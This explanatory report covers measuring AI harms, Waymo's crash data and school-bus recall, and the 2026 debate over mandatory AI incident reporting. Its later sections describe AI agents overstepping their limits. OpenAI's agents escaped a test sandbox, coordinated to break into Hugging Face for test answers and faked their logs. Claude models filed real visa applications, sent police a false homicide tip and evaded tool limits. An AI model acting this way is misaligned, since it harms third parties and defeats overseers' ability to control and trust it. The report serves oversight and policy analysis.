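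Organisations that follow NIST's MAP 5.1 can rate the magnitude of an impact in words. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) adapted a five-level scale from NIST's older guide to assessing security risks. The levels are negligible effects, limited effects, serious effects, a severe or catastrophic effect, and multiple severe or catastrophic effects. They also added factors that could make an impact catastrophic for society as a whole. Averaging these ratings can mislead, because the scale ranks harms without defining how many limited harms equal one severe harm.

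The incident rate can also fall while the worst cases become more serious. Trout and colleagues found fewer incidents per unit of use, but they point out that the most serious cases went from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

A developer could guard against this by calculating a separate harm rate for each level of severity. For self-harm, the lowest level might be a sympathetic reply that leaves out a helpline, and the highest might be a reply that helps someone plan a suicide. The most serious replies would be the hardest to count. If they occurred in one relevant conversation in 10,000, there would have been about 1,200 in the United States in 2025. Clinicians who read a random sample of 1,000 relevant conversations would still have a 90% chance of finding none.

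## What Waymo's crash reports and a school district's complaints showed

US companies must report crashes involving driverless cars, whereas nobody counts the chatbot conversations that lead to an injury. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also publishes how far its cars have driven, so anyone can calculate its harm rate with little guesswork about unreported cases. That rate is much lower than for human drivers. Yet in autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The crash figures did not include these incidents because the cars had not hit anyone.

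### Which crashes companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The order applies to companies that make or operate driverless vehicles, and to makers of driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*, these companies must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian.

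NHTSA requires companies to report the more serious crashes within five calendar days of learning about them. Companies with driverless vehicles report their other crashes monthly.

The order's third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025, after speculation that the new administration would repeal the order. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that NHTSA kept the basic structure and eased some of the duties. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes. Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, describe an earlier amendment that gave them five days to report less serious ones. The 2025 amendment also removed the postcode from the reporting form, which made it harder for outsiders to match crashes to local conditions. NHTSA restored the postcode that September.

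NHTSA publishes data from the reports. Some companies had classified driver-assistance systems as driverless, or the reverse, and NHTSA is working with them to correct this. The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule. It also asked for comments on extending and changing the order. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, the non-profit Consumer Reports called mandatory incident reporting "essential".

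### How Waymo compares with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo lists 92.1 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

Waymo's researchers calculate a human benchmark by dividing the number of crashes police recorded in the same areas by the estimated distance people drove there. They include only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, and exclude freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense districts.

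People do not report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo's researchers multiply the injury crash rate for human drivers by about 1.47 (100/68). They do not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as these drivers if researchers compared it with the rate of one crash in 200 miles.

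The table compares the number of Waymo crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The 95% intervals are calculated from Waymo's rounded counts, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
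| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because a robotaxi can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

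The most recent peer-reviewed paper behind this method, by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo reports that the paper found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. Serious injuries fell by 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. That is about two serious crashes over that distance instead of 12 or 13. With so few crashes, the true reduction could have been anywhere from roughly 40% to 98%. The newer data narrow that range considerably.

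### Whether the comparison is fair

The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor standard for either city. Waymo's own rates are 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix. Waymo's adjustment accounts for where its cars drive but not when, although human crash rates are higher late at night. None of its five areas gets much snow, so the results cannot show how the cars would perform in a northern winter.

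Critics can also object that the average driver is too low a standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on current road safety, and that nobody has good data on how far sober drivers travel. An insurance claims study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses the objection about old cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human drivers overall.

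Robotaxis sometimes travel empty, with fewer people inside to injure, but this probably doesn't explain most of Waymo's reduction in injuries. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries.

Waymo's own researchers make these comparisons, and the company benefits from a good result. But the journal's independent reviewers checked the method, and anyone can download the list of crash reports behind each figure and repeat the calculation. NHTSA can investigate a company it suspects of leaving crashes out. The mileage is harder to check because it comes from Waymo.

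The reduction in injury crashes would remain even if the human benchmark had sizeable errors. Without any correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. It would disappear only if the benchmark were more than five times the true human crash rate.

### Why the record on deaths is still too short

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically reliable result. To estimate how far they would have to drive, suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is then e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles with no fatal crashes, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

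Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the US rate. A company would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars were safer. With one fatal crash it would need about 470 million miles, and with two about 630 million. Waymo has not yet driven 300 million miles, and its three crashes involving serious injury or death may include fatal ones.

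The distance also depends on how much safer the cars really are. These are the miles needed for at least an 80% chance of showing an improvement at 95% confidence:

| True reduction in fatal crashes | Miles needed |
|---:|---:|
| 95% | 300 million |
| 80% | 630 million |
| 50% | 1.9 billion |
| 20% | 14 billion |

Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and drove roughly 170 million more over the next year. At that pace, it would reach 630 million in 2028 and 1.9 billion in about 2036, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

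Simulation can provide earlier evidence. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with their own system. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. But reconstructions of human crashes can miss dangers from mistakes that human drivers seldom make.

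### How the cars came to pass stopped school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading. Waymo's cars could already recognise this situation. They also had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles.

In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. With the new software, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on. The effect was unanticipated because it came from the change interacting with a feature that had previously worked acceptably.

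Waymo says its own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped bus and along its other side while children were getting off. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible.

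NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists that one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. Because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

### What the school district found

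The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District to search video from the cameras on its buses. An assistant chief of the district's police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo. The cameras were part of an existing programme to catch drivers who pass stopped buses. Software selects possible violations, a contractor's staff filter them, and district police decide whether to send the vehicle's owner a citation. The district therefore had a record of illegal passes that did not depend on a crash, a complaint or Waymo's cooperation.

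Waymo began installing a fix on 5 November and wrote to the district that day, saying it had made software updates. On 20 November the district's lawyers replied with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

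Those five violations show that the letter had reassured the district too early. They are not evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November, three days after the latest of the 19 violations.

Four days after the district's demand, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had paused its service and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to pause and said the new software made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had already updated them all, so they needed no further work.

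### Whether the fix worked

The violations continued, and the district recorded another on 1 December (FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). On 19 December, a Waymo car used the opposite lane to pass a bus as a child prepared to cross (Education Week, 2026). The district's total for the school year later reached 24 (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

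A case on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it. Fixing the software's prediction error could not have prevented the assistant's mistake.

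On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a company's repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. If NHTSA's count includes the district's first 19 violations, at least 20 more must have followed, far more than the few later ones Austin had publicly recorded.

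The finding doesn't show that the fix failed, because most incidents could have come after it even if it had reduced the rate. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period after it may cover most of a year and a growing fleet. To compare the two rates, outsiders would need to know how many incidents occurred and how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus in each period. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

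Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation.

### Why the crash rate missed the problem

The Standing General Order covers crashes, so a company doesn't have to report a car that passes a bus without causing one. The order worked as intended after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. NHTSA heard from Waymo that day and received the formal report five days later.

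Even a serious crash at a school bus would barely have changed Waymo's overall results. It would have raised the total number of serious crashes from three to four, against 58 expected from human drivers, and lowered the reduction from 95% to 93%. Waymo's comparison also combines many software versions, because each version has too few crashes to analyse separately. A fault introduced in one release that affects one kind of encounter is therefore very hard to detect in the comparison.

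The absence of collisions also doesn't show that the behaviour was safe. Waymo's vehicles illegally passed school buses 25 times without a collision, counting Austin's first 19 violations and six in Atlanta. By the 3/*n* rule, the chance of hitting someone on each pass could still have been as high as 3/25, or 12%. The true risk is surely much lower, since human drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States, but Waymo's 25 passes are too few to show that.

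Those human violations also make it hard to say whether Waymo was worse than other drivers. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in the Austin district. Waymo's 24 would be about one in 290. Waymo's cars did better than average only if they accounted for more than one in 290 encounters with stopped buses. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That count, unlike total mileage, would show how often the cars could have passed a bus illegally.

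Waymo says its own engineers found the cause of the fault in October, before the district's letter, while investigating a rise in such incidents. But the media report from Atlanta led both NHTSA and the district to look into the problem, and the district's videos showed that the problem continued after Waymo said it had made updates. The district could also describe dangers that a count of injuries leaves out, such as a car driving past while a child was still standing in the road.

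In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department said that three of the company's cars had driven into closed construction zones and that another had tried to get past a police car slowing traffic. Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one over driving in closed freeway lanes and one over intersections where a person directs traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes. Waymo's comparison with human drivers would have left out any that did occur, because it covers only surface streets.

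## The Hugging Face breach and the duty to report incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face's computers. No US law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone, whereas Waymo has to tell a federal agency about even minor crashes. OpenAI still informed the public, law enforcement and the European Union. California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report, and policymakers and companies have since argued about whether to widen the duty to report.

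### How the breach came to light

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, so it had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing so. It kept the agents in an isolated test environment without open internet access. Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company, but they got out, inferred that Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models, might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them.

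Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. It informed law enforcement and announced the breach on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. A spokesperson said OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

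More details emerged over the next five weeks. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' openness. In August, OpenAI staff revealed at a security conference that the agents had worked together through message boards (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published an outside investigation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found the message board, 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

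OpenAI let the investigators examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The public therefore learned much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI knew at the time.

The disclosure prompted other developers to look for similar events. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and Meta disclosed an incident. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported one from its own testing, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts.

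Companies did not always report incidents promptly. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

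### What Anthropic disclosed in October

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on less serious behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of one of its tools. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world effect. Some involved US government websites, so Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

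In one case, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had not processed any of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

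The two monthly counts do not show whether the behaviour became more common, because Anthropic may have run the test more often in August.

In another case, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model sent the tip in July, and that Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Police criticised the delay. Most of it came before Anthropic knew what had happened, so a legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have made little difference. Better monitoring would have helped more. In the Australian case, by contrast, OpenAI knew about the breach for a month before it told the government, and a deadline could have shortened that wait.

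### What the laws require

Laws generally require companies to report only serious incidents, and each law sets its own threshold. The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties, one for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) and one for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants (Article 73). A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the Article 55 duty.

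| Rule | Who reports | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | No routine publication |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office | No routine publication |
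| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The same harms as Article 55 | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure | National authorities | No routine publication |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or law enforcement in urgent cases | An annual anonymised summary from 2027 |
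| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | A new state oversight office | An annual report |

The developers' duties under Article 55 began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the breach. Article 73 was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later.

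Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose models, which California identifies by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and takes effect at the start of 2027.

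Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that existing state laws require a developer's report to include little more than the date and a brief summary. An official who received such a report could not calculate how often the failure occurs.

### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three depend on actual harm:

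- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), and this leads to death or injury
- developers lose control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, so it could qualify only under the fourth category, which covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

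At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's wording is less clear than that. Arnold and Llerena point out that the test was designed to measure hacking ability, and that OpenAI had apparently not planned for an attack on a real company. On their reading, the breach arguably meets the second condition.

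In July they were less sure about deception, because no public evidence showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Sixteen days after Snow's testimony, METR and Redwood Research published findings on the faked logs that make the first condition easier to meet. The third condition remains the hardest to meet, because the breach did little damage, far less than 50 deaths.

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that, under the present wording, a company must decide whether an incident shows greater catastrophic risk before it has to tell anyone about it. The company has the most to lose from a report, and governments want incident reports partly so that they can make that judgement themselves.

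State legislators cannot easily tell how companies are making that decision. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of reports could mean that no incidents qualified, that companies read the definition narrowly, or that they ignored the law.

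### Why OpenAI notified the EU

The AI Act's definition may not have covered the breach either. The agents did not kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, and Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. But the European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, also lists serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to report them. That commitment is a likely reason for the notification, even if the Act did not require one.

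The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which Euronews described in October as the first test of how the EU would enforce these rules. Neither the EU nor California requires anyone outside the company to investigate an incident, and neither requires developers to routinely share the lessons with one another.

### What the federal government did

On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and an agreement with the leading AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies rather than regulating them. The signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, committed to controls and audits. President Trump then set up a task force called the Super Intelligence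 Force.

Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the visa applications prompted the task force's first action. On 9 October it told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

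The next day NIST, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary practices covering incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Incidents in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving belong in a different category.

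The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Companies can report both control incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Under the practices, companies should also preserve evidence, keep logs that agents cannot alter, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

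The definitions matter because the events of 2026 meet some of their thresholds and not others. The table applies each definition to four cases, including a child who suffers lasting liver damage after a pharmacy chatbot gives a wrong dose. Except for what California officials said and what OpenAI reported, the entries are interpretations of the wording, not official decisions.

| Event | California and New York | EU Article 55 and code | Federal voluntary practices |
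|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No, according to California officials | Probably under the code; OpenAI reported it | Yes |
| 20 visa applications | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| False homicide tip | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Child harmed by a wrong dose | Probably not | Possibly, as serious harm to health | No |

Of the first three cases, the federal practices cover the most, but they are voluntary. They also leave out the child's case, because the chatbot was answering a question as instructed and got it wrong.

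In November the task force discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Marchive's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) reports that it also urged regulators not to treat AI companies harshly when their models carry out cyberattacks. Stan's *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (2026) describes a December memo that eases liability for companies that voluntarily report cyber threats. The existing US law on sharing such information was due to expire that month, according to Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026).

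Congress could create a more permanent system by passing H.R. 9333, the incident-reporting bill introduced in June. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report when their agents broke out.

### The case for a wider duty

In September 2026 the think tank GovAI proposed seven changes to state and EU rules in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Most of them address a problem that arose in one of the summer's incidents:

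| Recommendation | Related problem in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The state laws mostly wait for death, injury or enormous damage |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
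| Specify what data developers must keep | Some of the agents faked their own logs |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | A frank report can expose a company to penalties |
| Require developers to fix failures and share lessons, and check that they do | Several companies had similar incidents |

The last problem is good evidence for wider reporting. After OpenAI's announcement, other developers looked for similar incidents and found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed. If a duty to report near misses had existed in May, when OpenAI first noticed irregular activity, other companies might have started looking before the attack on Hugging Face. That depends on whether OpenAI understood what it had seen, a question the outside investigators had agreed not to examine.

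Voluntary reports are also an unreliable guide to which developers have had incidents. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped from their test environments, KQED warned that other developers' silence did not mean they had avoided such failures. Meta and Google later acknowledged incidents of their own. Ranking the companies by the number of disclosures in July would have penalised the two that reported first.

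OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter bill but now wants California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to also cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach but probably not the visa applications or the false tip, because the models submitted those through forms open to anyone.

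Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, support SB 53's general approach, in which companies disclose evidence and officials check it. But they conclude that California must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

### Reports from outside the frontier companies

Even a much wider duty on OpenAI and its main rivals would miss agents that other organisations run. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) criticises New York's law for this gap. Matias and Zhang work with the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, which has studied how algorithms behave for more than a decade.

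They first object to the law's threshold. New York decides which models to cover by the money and computing power used to train them, but the damage an agent can do depends more on how independently it acts, where someone uses it, and which tools it controls. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models people can run on their own computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to another, and adapt its strategy as it spread.

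Open-weight models create another gap because their developers cannot see what users do with them. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build and deploy agents. They also call for common standards for incident reports and investigations, cheaper ways to report, and rules on investigators' conflicts of interest.

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) studied reporting systems in other fields and argued for combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. California already has part of such a system. Members of the public can use the state's confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the portal is for critical safety incidents and risk summaries. A pharmacy that noticed its chatbot giving wrong doses would have little reason to think it should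 use the portal.

### The objections

Reports of near misses could overwhelm the officials who receive them. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a month, and in one task out of 10,000 an agent tries to get around a restriction and fails. The company would report 1,000 near misses a month. If an official spent two hours on each, the government would need about 12 full-time staff for this one company, and they might overlook the few reports that mattered.

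Reporting also takes up engineers' time when they are trying to contain the damage. Arnold and Llerena answer both concerns by separating urgent notices from routine ones. A company could send a short notice of a serious incident at once and a full account after it has dealt with the problem. It could report less serious events periodically, combined and without names. For the company above, a monthly report might describe the ten worst near misses and state that there were 1,000 in 10 million tasks, so that officials could track the rate from month to month.

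A badly designed duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a law that requires a report only when a risk assessment finds something, but sets no minimum standard for the assessment. A company can then avoid reporting by doing a careless assessment or none at all. A company with poor monitoring will also detect fewer near misses, so it will have fewer to report. A low number of reports is therefore reassuring only if an outsider has checked how the company looked for problems.

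Publishing incident reports can create risks. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations in its October report, partly to avoid revealing weaknesses in their systems. Companies also worry that reports could reveal trade secrets. Confidential reports to officials reduce these risks, but the lessons may not reach anyone outside the office that receives them. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that limit what officials can share about companies' internal use of AI, because federal agencies may be better able to act on the information.

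Some people doubt that legal duties to report incidents are necessary. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes an October test in which agents run by the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published full accounts although nobody required them to. Neely argues that each had a strong reason to be open because it knew the other would publish.

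Relying on publicity works when the affected party notices what happened. Hugging Face noticed its breach and announced it before OpenAI came forward. The Philadelphia police and the State Department apparently learned of their incidents from Anthropic. A less open company could have kept quiet about similar cases, so publicity cannot replace a duty to report.

Liability, which McGregor of the AI Incident Database blames for companies' silence, is the hardest objection to answer. Hoefer warns that a candid report could help regulators, prosecutors and people who sue. OpenAI's experience partly supports this concern. After it disclosed the breach, California's attorney general announced an investigation, members of Congress demanded documents, and the EU opened its own investigation. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway.

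Companies may also face less legal risk than they fear. According to Fischer and Presta, the main US law against hacking requires proof that the attacker intended to gain access without permission, which is hard to show when an AI system acts on its own. Regulators and people who suffer losses can still bring other kinds of case.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests two ways to overcome companies' reluctance to report. Governments could protect them from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Alternatively, developers joining a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. The deposit would give companies a financial reason to report without limiting anyone's right to sue, but it would have to be large to matter to a company of OpenAI's size.

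### Whether protection from punishment makes people more candid

Aviation has used incident reporting for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots about the danger, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

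The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports the following year. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA waives the penalty for a pilot who reports within 10 days, but only if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. NASA has received more than two million reports.

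That total shows that pilots and other staff are willing to use the system, but not how many would have reported without the protection. Denmark provides a before-and-after comparison. In 2001 its parliament made reporting mandatory and confidential for air traffic controllers. It protected those who reported their mistakes and allowed penalties for those who did not. Reports to the country's air traffic control company rose from about 15 in the previous year to about 980 in the first year of the new system.

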